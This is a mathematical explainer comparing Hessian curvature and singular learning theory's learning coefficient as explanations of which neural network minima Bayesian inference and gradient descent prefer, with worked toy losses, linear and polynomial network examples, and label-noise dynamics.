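# Degeneracy and curvature as rival accounts of which solutions neural networks prefer

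## Curvature and the learning coefficient as two scores for a minimum

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each setting of the parameters has a loss, a number that measures the network's errors on a set of training examples. Training is a search for settings with low loss. Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many settings reach almost the same low loss, and these can behave quite differently on new inputs.

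Two theories offer a reason why learning should favour some of these solutions over others. The older one, which goes back to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1997 paper on flat minima, is based on curvature, or how steeply the loss rises around a solution. The newer one comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe built on algebraic geometry. It is based on degeneracy, or how much freedom there is to change the parameters near a solution while keeping the loss almost the same. Degeneracy is nearly the same as flatness for some minima, but not for all, and the formulas behind the two ideas help show where they differ.

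### Loss, posterior and free energy

The vector w contains all d parameters, and L(w) is the average loss per example. A minimum is a point from which no small step lowers the loss. The slope there is zero, so the lowest-order description of the loss's shape comes from its second derivatives, which form the Hessian matrix H. Its eigenvalues, called the Hessian spectrum, are the curvatures in d mutually perpendicular directions. A small step of length t in a direction with eigenvalue h raises the loss by about ½ht². When h is zero, the Hessian is the same whether the loss is exactly constant in that direction or rises more slowly than t², for example as t⁴.

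The notion of preference comes from Bayesian statistics. It starts with a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameters before any data arrive. Suppose the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to each example, as in ordinary classification. After n examples, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by e^(−nL(w)) and rescales the result to sum to one, which gives the posterior. The posterior mass of a region around a minimum is proportional to the integral of e^(−nL(w))φ(w) over that region, and minus the logarithm of this integral is the region's free energy, F. A region whose free energy is lower by 3 has about e³, or 20, times as much posterior mass. The preferred region is the one with the lowest free energy. Because the integral covers a whole region, a wide basin can be preferred to a slightly deeper but narrower one.

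Training may not find the solutions that the posterior prefers. Engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on small random batches of examples. No step of this procedure samples from a posterior. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls it a central open question whether gradient descent selects solutions in the way the Bayesian theory describes. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, suspect that it does, but acknowledge that the rigorous results cover only Bayesian learning.

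### A minimum that curves upward in every direction

Suppose every eigenvalue at the minimum w* is positive, so that the Hessian has full rank. Near w* the loss is then L(w*) plus a quadratic bowl, and when n is large the factor e^(−nL) is negligible wherever that approximation is poor. What is left to integrate is a d-dimensional bell curve, whose integral is (2π/n)^(d/2) divided by the square root of the determinant of H. Taking minus the logarithm gives the Laplace formula:

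F ≈ nL(w*) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H + constants

The constants depend on d and on the prior density at w*. Since the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, each direction contributes separately to the free energy, and a direction with curvature h adds ½ log n + ½ log h. The posterior has a width of order 1/√(nh) in that direction, so the free energy is larger when the posterior occupies a smaller region.

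This is the best Bayesian argument for the curvature account. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, read the determinant term as an Occam factor, roughly the fraction of the prior's parameter space consistent with the data. The fraction is small for a sharp minimum because its parameters must be finely tuned. They proposed that noise in small training batches pushes networks towards minima that do well on this score.

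### Degenerate minima and the learning coefficient

The derivation fails if any eigenvalue is zero. The determinant is then zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the bell curve has no finite width in the flat direction. Zero eigenvalues arise easily in neural networks. In Levine's example, one column of a weight matrix is zero, so the corresponding row of the preceding matrix can take any values without affecting the output.

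Some degeneracy is harmless. Liam Carroll's *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* describes the minimally singular case, in which the loss is a sum of squares in r directions and constant in the rest. The parameters for the constant directions can be removed, and the Laplace argument then works with r in place of d. But counting the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues does not give the effective dimension in general. The Hessian can be zero at a minimum even when the loss rises as the parameters move away, and the count would then give the model zero effective dimensions, which is absurd.

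Watanabe's formula covers all these cases:

F = nL(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

Here λ is the learning coefficient and m the multiplicity. Both come from a volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters near w* whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some positive constant c, a positive rational number λ and a positive integer m. (Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold, the "RLCT" of Carroll's title.) When the volume is that around one particular solution, λ is the local learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues offer a reading in terms of information: when m is 1, specifying the low-loss region to half the previous tolerance costs λ additional bits. A low λ means that good parameters stay plentiful as the standard rises.

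The volume enters the free energy because the factor e^(−nL) barely reduces the weight of parameters whose excess loss is well below 1/n and nearly eliminates the contribution of those whose excess loss is well above it. The posterior mass near w* is therefore roughly e^(−nL(w*)) V(1/n), and −log V(1/n) is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n − log c.

Some losses in two parameters, x and y, illustrate how the exponent depends on the loss. The areas are for small ε, within the square where x and y are both between −1 and 1.

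| Loss | Area within ε of the minimum | λ | m | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | πε | 1 | 1 | 2, 2 |
| x² | 4√ε | ½ | 1 | 2, 0 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | about 3.7√ε | ½ | 1 | 0, 0 |
| x²y² | about 2√ε log(1/ε) | ½ | 2 | 0, 0 |

When the tolerance shrinks a hundredfold, the disc for x² + y² loses 99% of its area. The strip for x² loses only 90%, because it narrows but keeps its length. The region for x⁴ + y⁴ also loses 90%, even though both parameters affect the loss. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) states the rule for sums of this kind, in which a quadratic direction contributes ½ to λ, a quartic direction ¼ and an unused direction nothing. The rule doesn't apply to x²y² because its minima form two crossing lines. The crossing produces the logarithm and therefore the multiplicity of 2.

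More generally, a suitable change of coordinates separates the quadratic directions from the rest. Each quadratic direction adds ½ to λ, and the rest of λ comes from a lower-dimensional problem in the remaining directions, as *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) sets out. So λ is at least half the Hessian rank, as Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the two quantities are equal when the loss is locally a sum of squares but may differ otherwise.

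Watanabe's formula requires the loss to be analytic (equal to its Taylor series near each point), w* to be at least as degenerate as any equally good point nearby, and the variance of the log-likelihood ratio to be suitably bounded near the optimum. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable that last assumption is for real data. The formula also applies only in the limit of large n.

### Which term wins

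When λ = d/2 and m = 1, Watanabe's formula agrees with Laplace's in the terms that grow with n. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) presents this special case alongside the general one. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) note in *From Global to Local* that at a full-rank minimum, the constant c in the volume law equals 1/√(det H) up to a numerical factor. The curvature term in Laplace's formula is therefore part of the bounded term in Watanabe's.

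Loss therefore counts in proportion to n, degeneracy to log n, and multiplicity to log log n, while the contribution of curvature does not grow with n. With a million examples, log n is about 13.8 and log log n about 2.6. If two minima have equal loss and their learning coefficients differ by 1, the more degenerate one has a million times more posterior mass, other things equal. Curvature alone would cancel that lead only if the determinant at the other minimum were 10¹² times smaller, whereas a loss advantage of 0.000014 per example would be enough. Loss matters more relative to degeneracy as n grows, and Hoogland and colleagues describe how a minimum with lower loss and higher λ can overtake a more degenerate one at some critical n.

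"Constant" here means only that the term does not grow with n, and it can still be very large. Halving every eigenvalue at a full-rank minimum of a network with a million parameters lowers the free energy by about 347,000, as much as reducing λ by 25,000 would at a million examples. Degeneracy outweighs curvature once n is large enough, but a real network's dataset may be too small for that.

In the Bayesian setting, λ also affects how well the model predicts new data. Levine gives the expected generalisation error, to leading order, as λ/n when the model can represent the truth exactly.

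### The several curvature scores

The curvature account is less unified than the degeneracy account, because there are many ways to boil a Hessian spectrum down to one number.

The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) reports that researchers at first thought it a good gauge of generalisation, but that in some later experiments, networks that were sharper by this measure had a smaller gap between training and test performance. The largest eigenvalue also misses most of the curvature. In the networks that *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) examined, its median share of the sum of the eigenvalues was only 12 to 14%.

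That sum is the trace, which *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) describes as a natural measure of average curvature. Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every parameter raises the loss on average by about ½σ² times the trace. Flat directions add nothing to the trace, so the trace alone does not show how many there are.

The Laplace formula uses the determinant as its score, but the determinant is zero at a degenerate minimum and so is useless there. One repair is to multiply only the nonzero eigenvalues. This gives the right curvature factor for a minimally singular minimum, but the result depends on which tiny eigenvalues the analyst treats as zero. An eigenvalue of 10⁻¹⁰ lowers ½ log det H by 11.5, while an eigenvalue of exactly zero is left out. Smith and Le proposed a smoother score as an approximation away from minima. They divide each eigenvalue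 by the regularisation coefficient (the strength of the penalty on large parameters) and sum the logarithms of only those ratios that are at least one, so an eigenvalue's contribution falls gradually to zero as it shrinks.

The largest eigenvalue, trace and determinant of the Hessian can rank the same two minima in opposite orders. A minimum with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 is sharper than one with eigenvalues 3 and 3 by largest eigenvalue (10 against 3) and by trace (10.1 against 6). It is flatter by determinant (1 against 9), the score that bears on posterior mass. If its larger eigenvalue were 5 instead of 10, it would also be flatter by trace (5.1 against 6).

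Shoham and colleagues favour another quantity, the soft rank, which sums h/(h + α) over the eigenvalues h of the Hessian, where α is the strength of the same kind of penalty. Large eigenvalues contribute nearly one and small ones nearly zero. As α goes to zero, the soft rank becomes the Hessian rank, which is exactly 2λ at a minimally singular minimum, so in this case the flatness score and the learning coefficient are equivalent.

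### Where the rankings part

Two minima can have the same Hessian spectrum but different learning coefficients. At the origin, the Hessians of x⁴ + y⁴ and x²y⁴ are both zero, so every score in the previous section is the same for both, yet λ is ½ for the first and ¼ for the second. The difference comes from how the loss rises beyond second order, which cannot be computed from the Hessian.

Two minima can also have the same learning coefficient but different curvature. For ax² + by² + cz² with positive a, b and c, the learning coefficient λ is always 3/2. Multiplying a, b and c by 100 leaves λ unchanged but makes the Hessian determinant a million times larger. Hoogland and colleagues warn for this reason against picturing λ as the breadth of a basin.

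A difference in the learning coefficient eventually affects free energy more than a difference in curvature does. The millionfold difference in the determinant adds 6.9 to the free energy at any n large enough for the Laplace formula to hold. The free energy gap between x⁴ + y⁴ and x²y⁴ is ¼ log n, apart from constants, so it grows without limit, though it does not reach 6.9 until n is a trillion.

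## Minima with the same Hessian spectrum and different learning coefficients

The Hessian at a minimum confines the learning coefficient to an interval but does not determine its exact value. The interval widens with the number of zero eigenvalues.

### The interval that the Hessian allows

Take a minimum w* with Hessian rank r, and write K for the excess loss L(w) − L(w*), which is never negative near w*. What separates the quadratic directions from the rest is the splitting lemma, a standard result of singularity theory. It states that a smooth change of coordinates around w* gives K the form

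K = u₁² + … + uᵣ² + g(v)

Here u has r coordinates and v has the remaining d − r. The remainder g and its first and second derivatives are all zero at the minimum.

Muta and Imaizumi include a proof, which starts by rotating the parameters so that the first r coordinates, u, are the directions of positive curvature. For each fixed value of the other coordinates, v, the loss has one lowest point in u near w*, because it curves upward in those directions. As v varies, these points form the floor of a valley. Measuring u from the valley floor removes the terms linear in u, and stretching u turns the remaining terms in u into a sum of squares. The remainder g(v) is the height of the valley floor. The stretching discards the sizes of the positive eigenvalues, so only their number can affect λ.

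If the loss is analytic, g begins at order four or higher, because a cubic part would change sign between v and −v and push the loss below its minimum on one side.

The volume law then splits in two. The change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it leaves the exponent alone. For K to be at most ε, g(v) must be at most ε and u must lie in a ball of radius at most √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(r/2). Conversely, any v with g(v) below ε/2 leaves room for a ball of radius √(ε/2). Up to constant factors, V(ε) is therefore ε^(r/2) times the volume of the points v with g(v) ≤ ε, and the exponents add:

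λ = r/2 + λ(g)

Since λ(g) cannot be negative, Muta and Imaizumi's lower bound of r/2 follows. Equality holds only if g is zero throughout a neighbourhood of the minimum, that is, only if the minimum is minimally singular.

The upper bound takes one more step. Because g has order at least four, g(v) ≤ C|v|⁴ near the minimum for some constant C. Every v within a distance (ε/C)^(1/4) of the minimum therefore has g(v) ≤ ε. These points fill a ball whose volume is proportional to ε^((d−r)/4), so λ(g) is at most (d − r)/4. Together:

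r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4

Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, states the upper bound as (d + r)/4 for networks with polynomial activations, citing Shaowei Lin. In that version, d excludes directions of exact symmetry, such as scaling up a neuron's incoming weights while scaling down its outgoing ones to compensate. Moving along these directions never changes the function, so they add nothing to λ, and excluding them tightens the bound.

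In a network with a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 100,000, λ could be anywhere from 50,000 to 275,000.

### Matched spectra in two parameters

The losses x² + y⁴, x² + y⁶ and x² all have Hessian eigenvalues 2 and 0 at the origin, but their learning coefficients are ¾, ⅔ and ½. Learning coefficients for this spectrum range from ½ to ¾, so x² and x² + y⁴ lie at opposite ends of the range.

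The practical size of the difference depends on n, the number of examples. The table shows the integral of e^(−n × loss) over the y direction alone, for a million examples and a uniform prior between −1 and 1. This integral gives the relative posterior mass.

| Rise in loss along y | Curvature at y = 0 | Contribution to λ | Integral at n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y² | 2 | ½ | 0.0018 |
| y⁴ | 0 | ¼ | 0.057 |
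| y⁶ | 0 | 1/6 | 0.19 |
| y⁸ | 0 | ⅛ | 0.33 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The posterior thus favours x² + y⁶ over x² + y⁴ by a factor of about 3.2, and x² over x² + y⁴ by about 35. The factor of 3.2 is modest and grows only as n^(1/12), reaching 10 when n is close to a trillion. But the factors for separate directions multiply. Replacing ten fourth-power directions with sixth-power ones gives a factor of about 126,000, and replacing a hundred gives about 10⁵¹, though the Hessian is the same in every comparison.

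Measuring how the loss rises from the minimum along the zero-eigenvalue direction can give the wrong g, because the valley floor may bend away from that direction. For example, (x − y²)², which expands to x² − 2xy² + y⁴, has the same Hessian spectrum at the origin as x² + y⁴ and equals it along both axes. But it is zero along the whole parabola x = y², so its λ is ½, whereas x² + y⁴ has λ = ¾. It rises as y⁴ along the y axis because that axis leaves the parabola.

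When the Hessian is zero, the learning coefficient for two parameters can range from 0 to ½. Of the two zero-Hessian losses compared earlier, x⁴ + y⁴ has a coefficient of ½ and x²y⁴ has a coefficient of ¼. The second coefficient is the exponent of the leading term in the area where x²y⁴ ≤ ε, which is 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε inside the square used in the earlier table.

This second loss arises in a tiny network that Graziani considers, with one input, one hidden neuron that raises its weighted input to the power p, and one output. The network computes b(ax)ᵖ, where x is the input and a and b are weights. If the true function is zero, the loss is proportional to b²a^(2p), and λ is 1/(2p) when p is at least 2. Setting p = 2 gives x²y⁴ with b in place of x and a in place of y, so λ = 1/4. Setting p = 3 gives λ = 1/6. The Hessian at a = b = 0 is zero in both cases.

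### Two crossing lines

With p = 1 the neuron is linear and the loss is x²y², the earlier example with two crossing lines of minima. Away from the crossing the Hessian isn't zero, so we can calculate the degeneracy of the crossing from ordinary curvature.

At a point (x, 0) away from the origin, the loss rises in the y direction with curvature 2x². The valley is steep far from the crossing and gets shallower towards it. A slice through the valley at x has posterior mass √(π/n)/|x|, by the usual bell-curve integral, provided that the valley is narrower than the square. That holds when |x| is well above 1/√n. Adding up the slices on both sides of the origin, from |x| = 1/√n to 1, gives

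2√(π/n) × log √n = √(π/n) log n

The strip that this sum omits has a mass of at most 4/√n, with no log n factor. The negative logarithm of the total mass is ½ log n − log log n plus a constant, which is Watanabe's formula with λ = ½ and m = 2. The extra log n in the mass therefore comes from the falling curvature along the valley. The Laplace formula breaks down at the crossing, but it works at almost every other point of the two lines, and summing its results there is enough to produce the log n factor.

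The same method gives λ = ¼ for x²y⁴. On the line x = 0 the curvature is 2y⁴, so the slice at each y has mass √(π/n)/y². Summing the slices down to |y| = n^(−1/4) gives a total proportional to n^(−1/4).

Both calculations require other minima nearby. The losses x² + y⁴ and x² + y⁶ each have a single minimum, so they have no neighbouring minima at which to measure curvature. Their Hessians differ only at points of higher loss, where the curvature along y is 12y² for the first and 30y⁴ for the second.

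The crossing raises the multiplicity from 1 to 2 but leaves λ unchanged, since λ is already ½ at (1, 0), far from the crossing. Multiplicity still matters at realistic n. At a million examples, the integral of e^(−nx²y²) over the square is 0.028, compared with 0.0033 for e^(−n(x⁴ + y⁴)), so two minima with the same Hessian and the same λ differ in mass by a factor of 8.5.

Adding a third line makes a bigger difference. The loss x²y²(x + y)² is zero on three lines through the origin, and λ is ½ at typical points on each line and ⅓ at the origin. All terms have degree six, so the loss stays within the tolerance ε on a disc around the origin with radius proportional to ε^(1/6). The disc's area is proportional to ε^(1/3), and the parts of the valleys outside it add an area of the same order.

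### The dispute over "broad basins"

The 2023 forum post *My impression of singular learning theory* drew a long argument over whether crossings add anything new. The post proposed a simpler theory, which treats the parameters as finitely many settings and counts how many of them implement each function. On this account, more settings implement simple functions, so learning finds those functions more often, and no algebraic geometry is necessary.

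One commenter agreed that much of this predates singular learning theory. The commenter thought the theory's new claim was that volume clusters where valleys intersect, but saw no mechanism that would draw gradient descent to those intersections rather than to broad basins in general. The post's author doubted that even this claim was new, because a worse singularity is one from which the parameters can move further with little increase in loss, which seemed to be the broad-basin idea again.

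Another participant offered x²y² as a test. Every point on the lines x = 0 and y = 0 implements the zero function, so counting the parameter settings that implement each function gives no reason to prefer (0, 0) to (0, 1). The author answered that the counting must allow for rounding. If a product xy smaller than some η counts as zero, the qualifying points include a disc of radius about √η around the crossing and a strip along each line that narrows with distance from the crossing. The author concluded that, in the limit of a fine grid, the crossing accounts for almost everything.

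That conclusion is too strong. The area of the square where |xy| < η is 4η(1 + log(1/η)), and the central part, where |x| and |y| are both below √η, has an area of only 4η. At η = 0.001, the centre has 13% of the area and the arms have the rest. The posterior behaves similarly. At a million examples, 42% of its mass lies where |x| and |y| are both below 0.1. Two valleys of constant width would have about 10% there, so the mass does concentrate near the crossing, but very slowly. The share does not reach 90% until there are around 10³⁹ examples.

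So for two lines, the broad-basin view is nearly adequate, as long as "broad" refers to curvature measured all along the valleys. The Hessian at the crossing alone would wrongly suggest a plateau with λ = 0. The three-line case gives more support to the degeneracy view, because λ is lower at the crossing than on any of the valleys, and the share of the mass beyond any fixed distance from the crossing shrinks as n^(−1/6).

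The thread also gives a general estimate of the volume near a singular minimum, in which each zero-curvature direction adds 1/3 to the exponent. But at a minimum each such direction adds at most 1/4, because cubic terms cannot occur.

A more practical objection is that if all the points on the lines implement the same function, it hardly matters which of them learning prefers. The reply is that training stops after finitely many steps, so the final parameters will be slightly off. An error of 0.01 in both parameters near (0, 0) gives a product of 0.0001, while the same error near (0, 1) gives about 0.01, which is a hundred times further from the correct function. This is a good reason to care about the crossing at (0, 0), though it concerns robustness to small errors more than the choice between different functions.

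### Linear networks with two layers

Larger linear networks have crossings of the same kind, and in them λ can differ more from the bounds. A two-layer linear network computes UVx, where V and U are weight matrices. Statisticians call the model reduced-rank regression when the hidden layer is narrower than the input and the output.

Suppose the true map is zero and the input, hidden and output layers all have width k. With suitably scaled inputs, the loss is the sum of the squared entries of UV. Each entry is a sum of products of two parameters, so the loss has degree four and the Hessian at U = V = 0 is zero. There are 2k² parameters, so the Hessian allows any λ from 0 to k²/2.

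Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out the exact value in 2005. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives it as 3k²/8 for even k and (3k² + 1)/8 for odd k. At width 2 it is 3/2, against an upper bound of 2. The general formula for linear networks of any depth in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) also gives 3/2, with multiplicity 1. A sum of eight fourth powers has the same zero Hessian but λ = 2. With a million examples, the minimum with λ = 3/2 would have about 1,000 times as much posterior mass around it as the one with λ = 2, other things equal.

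Curvature at neighbouring minima again explains the learning coefficient at the origin. At width 2, UV is zero whenever U sends every output of V to zero. In the largest family of such pairs, U and V both have rank one. Specifying U takes three numbers and specifying V takes two more, so the family has five dimensions out of eight. At a typical point in it, the loss rises quadratically in the other three directions, so the Hessian rank is 3 and λ is exactly 3/2. Two smaller families, one with U = 0 and one with V = 0, have a typical Hessian rank of 4 and a λ of 2. All three families meet at the origin, where λ is 3/2, the lowest of their values.

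At width 1 the network is the x²y² example, and the formula gives the expected ½. For every odd width, two families tie for the largest dimension, and Aoyagi's formula gives multiplicity 2. Adding a third 2×2 layer to the width-2 network raises the multiplicity m from 1 to 3 but leaves λ at 3/2, despite four more parameters. Bias terms add half the number of outputs to λ, however many layers have them, because they affect the function only through one combined offset per output.

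Muta and Imaizumi analyze a less symmetrical case in which the Hessian rank and λ directly conflict. Their network has three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, and 26 parameters in total. The true map has rank one, so it needs only one hidden unit. They compare three minima at which the network computes the true map exactly.

| Weights of the spare unit | Half the Hessian rank | λ |
|---|---|---|
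| Incoming zero, outgoing nonzero | 7 | 7 |
| Incoming nonzero, outgoing zero | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Both zero | 6 | 7 |

The minimum with both sets of weights at zero is the most degenerate by Hessian rank, but it has the same λ as the minimum where only the incoming weights are zero. The splitting lemma separates the quadratic directions, which contribute 6 to λ, from a remainder g. Here g behaves like |a|²|b|², where a contains nine outgoing weights and b two incoming ones, so its zero set is two flat spaces, a = 0 and b = 0, that cross. The λ of g is half the smaller number of weights, which is 1, so the total is 7. Someone who relied on the Hessian rank would overestimate this minimum's posterior mass by a factor of about n.

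### Nonlinear networks

Exact values of λ are rare for nonlinear networks, so most recent results are bounds. Kurumadani derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation function σ. With one input and one output, such a network computes the sum of aᵢσ(bᵢx) over its hidden units. Expanding σ as a power series makes the output a power series in x, in which the coefficient of xˢ is proportional to the sum of aᵢbᵢˢ. If the true function is zero, the loss penalises each of these sums, except that powers missing from the expansion of σ impose no condition on the weights.

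Kurumadani interprets the bound on 2λ as a shopping rule. With one input, one output and a true function of zero, each power s in σ's expansion is an item that can be bought once, at price s. The number of hidden units is both the budget and the maximum number of items. The shopper buys the lowest-priced items first and can buy a fraction of an item. The bound on 2λ is the total number of items bought, counting fractions.

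Suppose a network has four hidden units and eight parameters, with every weight at zero. The Hessian is then zero whichever activation the network uses, so the general bounds on the learning coefficient are 0 and 2.

| Activation | Powers in its expansion | Items bought with a budget of 4 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, σ(z) = z | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| tanh | 1, 3, 5, … | 2 | 1 |
| Swish, z/(1 + e^(−z)) | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | 2¼ | at most 9/8 |
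| e^z − 1 | 1, 2, 3, … | 2⅓ | 7/6 |

The values for tanh and e^z − 1 are exact, because Kurumadani's bound matches results Aoyagi had already proved for one input and evenly spaced powers. These minima have identical Hessians but differ in the activation function's behaviour beyond first order. At a million examples, the posterior masses of the linear and tanh networks again differ by a factor of about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

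With more inputs, the bound can be too high. For the linear network of width 2, the bound is 2, but the true value is 3/2. The derivation leaves out some special combinations of incoming weights, and Kurumadani notes that the true λ may be lower than the bound because of them.

ReLU networks need separate treatment because their loss need not be analytic. A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so it has a kink at zero. Muta and Imaizumi compared the number of large Hessian eigenvalues with twice the estimated learning coefficient in small networks whose true function was zero. The lower bound roughly held for networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but the ReLU results did not clearly support it. Aoyagi extends the exact formulas to ReLU networks by dividing the inputs into regions where each unit stays on or off, which makes the network linear within each region.

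In one class of deep networks, higher-order degeneracy can occur only where units are spare or switched off, as in the earlier examples. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, study fully connected networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power. They find that if the power is large enough, the Jacobian (the matrix of first derivatives of the network's function with respect to its parameters) has less than its maximum rank exactly when some neuron is inactive or redundant. An inactive neuron has all its incoming or all its outgoing weights at zero, and a redundant one has incoming weights proportional to another neuron's in the same layer.

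If a solution fits the true function exactly and the Jacobian has its maximum rank there, a change of coordinates turns the squared error into a sum of squares, so λ is half the Hessian rank. In these networks, λ can therefore differ from half the Hessian rank only at solutions with a removable neuron. The theorem requires powers higher than anyone uses in practice, above 18 for two layers of maximum width 2 and above 324 for three layers of maximum width 3.

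Graziani's result concerns a different kind of crossing, where the surface formed by the functions a polynomial network can compute crosses itself. At such a point, two unrelated settings of the parameters give the same function. λ doesn't fall there if the Jacobian has its maximum rank at every setting that gives the function, because the neighbourhood of each setting then looks like that of an ordinary solution. A crossing lowers λ only if the valleys meet in parameter space, as they do when a spare neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are both zero.

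## Minima with the same learning coefficient and different curvature

The learning coefficient can also stay fixed while the curvature changes, as in the earlier example of ax² + by² + cz². Hoogland and colleagues conclude from this example that λ does not measure curvature.

However, this example compares different losses, and rescaling x, y and z would turn any one into another. A single network whose solutions all have the same λ but different curvature is a harder test of the two accounts, because training has to end at one of those solutions.

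### A curve of solutions

The smallest such network has one input, one linear hidden unit and one output. It multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If the correct multiplier is a nonzero number t, and the inputs have a mean square of 1, the loss is (ab − t)². Every point on the curve ab = t is a perfect solution. (With t = 0 the curve becomes the two crossing lines of x²y².)

Near any of these solutions, u = ab − t is a valid coordinate, because ab changes at first order when the weights leave the curve. The loss is then u², which varies in one direction and is constant in the other. Every solution is therefore minimally singular, with λ = ½ and m = 1.

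The Hessian at a solution has eigenvalues 0 and 2(a² + b²). The largest eigenvalue, the trace and the product of the nonzero eigenvalues are all equal here, so for once the curvature scores cannot disagree. Since a² + b² is never less than 2|t|, the lowest possible curvature is 4|t|, which occurs where a and b have the same size. For t = 1:

| a | b | Nonzero eigenvalue | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | ½ |
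| 2 | 0.5 | 8.5 | ½ |
| 10 | 0.1 | 200 | ½ |
| 100 | 0.01 | 20,000 | ½ |

The curvature account picks the balanced solution (1, 1), along with its mirror image (−1, −1). The degeneracy account ranks all the solutions equally.

### The posterior along the curve

Curvature also enters the free energy, through the term that does not grow with n. Whether this makes the posterior favour the balanced solution depends on how one measures distance along the curve.

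With a flat prior, the posterior across the valley is a bell curve with area √(π/n)/√(a² + b²). A short piece of the valley at (1, 1) therefore has about seven times as much mass as a piece of the same length at (10, 0.1), however large n is.

But the steep parts of the valley are also long. Increasing a by a small amount da moves the solution a distance of √(a² + b²) da/|a| along the curve. Multiplying this length by the bell curve's area gives a mass of

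√(π/n) × da/|a|

The curvature cancels out, leaving the mass uniform in log a, so each doubling of a covers the same mass. The part of the curve from a = 0.5 to a = 2, which contains the balanced solution, is about 2.3 units long and has exactly the same mass as the part from a = 5 to a = 20, which is about 15 units long. This follows from a symmetry. Multiplying a by some factor and dividing b by it leaves both the loss and areas in the plane unchanged, so a region and its rescaled copy have the same mass under a flat prior.

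The posterior density per unit of length is therefore highest where a and b are balanced. Per unit of log a it is constant, and per unit of a it is ten times higher at (0.1, 10) than at (1, 1). None of these measures is obviously the correct one.

If both weights have a normal prior with variance 1, the posterior favours the flatter minimum. Its density per unit of log a is e⁴⁹ times higher at (1, 1) than at (10, 0.1). The prior penalises a² + b², which in this network happens to be half the curvature. Because the preference comes from the prior, more data do not strengthen it.

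### Noisy labels and the solvable model

Gradient descent with very small steps is not biased toward any point on the curve either. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, studies this same valley and notes that a² − b² stays constant in the limit of infinitely small steps. The starting point therefore determines where on the curve a run ends. For example, a run that starts with a² − b² = 99.99 and both weights positive ends at (10, 0.1).

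With steps of finite size η, the imbalance a² − b² is not conserved. If r is the current error in the product ab, a step changes a by −2ηrb and b by −2ηra, so it multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 4η²r². The imbalance therefore shrinks until the network fits the data. With random errors in the labels, r never settles at zero, and the weights continue to drift slowly towards balance. By Hofmann's formula, with η = 0.01 and label noise of standard deviation 0.1, the imbalance takes about 245,000 steps to fall by a factor of e near the balanced solution.

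In this one-output network, noise leads to the flattest solution. With several outputs it may not. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an exactly solved model, a network that is a product of D weight matrices. The labels come from a fixed linear map V plus noise with mean zero, the loss is squared error, and sharpness is measured by the trace of the Hessian. The solution relies on an approximation from earlier work rather than following training step by step. In this approximation, stochastic gradient descent with a small step size η minimises the loss plus η/4 times the mean squared length of the minibatch gradient. As η goes to zero, this selects the minima of the loss at which the gradient fluctuates least.

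The network has infinitely many exact solutions, some of them arbitrarily sharp. Yet all the solutions that minimise the fluctuation have the same Hessian spectrum, so the final sharpness does not depend on where training starts. The data also impose a minimum. If s is the sum of the singular values of V√Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, k is the number of outputs and v is the total variance of the inputs, no solution can have a trace below

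D × s^(2 − 2/D) × (kv)^(1/D)

Training reaches this minimum only if the label noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every output direction. Otherwise it ends somewhere sharper.

A small case of the model shows why. Take two layers, two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, two outputs, and the identity matrix for V. The network then amounts to two copies of the ab = 1 valley, one for each output, and the minimum trace is 4 + 4 = 8. Now let the label noise have standard deviation 1 in the first output and 0.1 in the second. The fluctuation is smallest at these weights:

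| Output | Label noise | First-layer weight a | Second-layer weight b | 2(a² + b²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.19 | 0.84 | 4.2 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.38 | 2.67 | 14.5 |

The trace is 18.7, more than twice the minimum. The gradient for a second-layer weight is the hidden unit's activity times the output's error. A large a in the quiet channel would make its hidden unit more active, so the gradient for the weight from that unit to the noisy output would fluctuate more. A large b in the quiet channel passes back only the quiet output's small errors. A small a and a large b therefore reduce the fluctuation, although they make the valley steeper.

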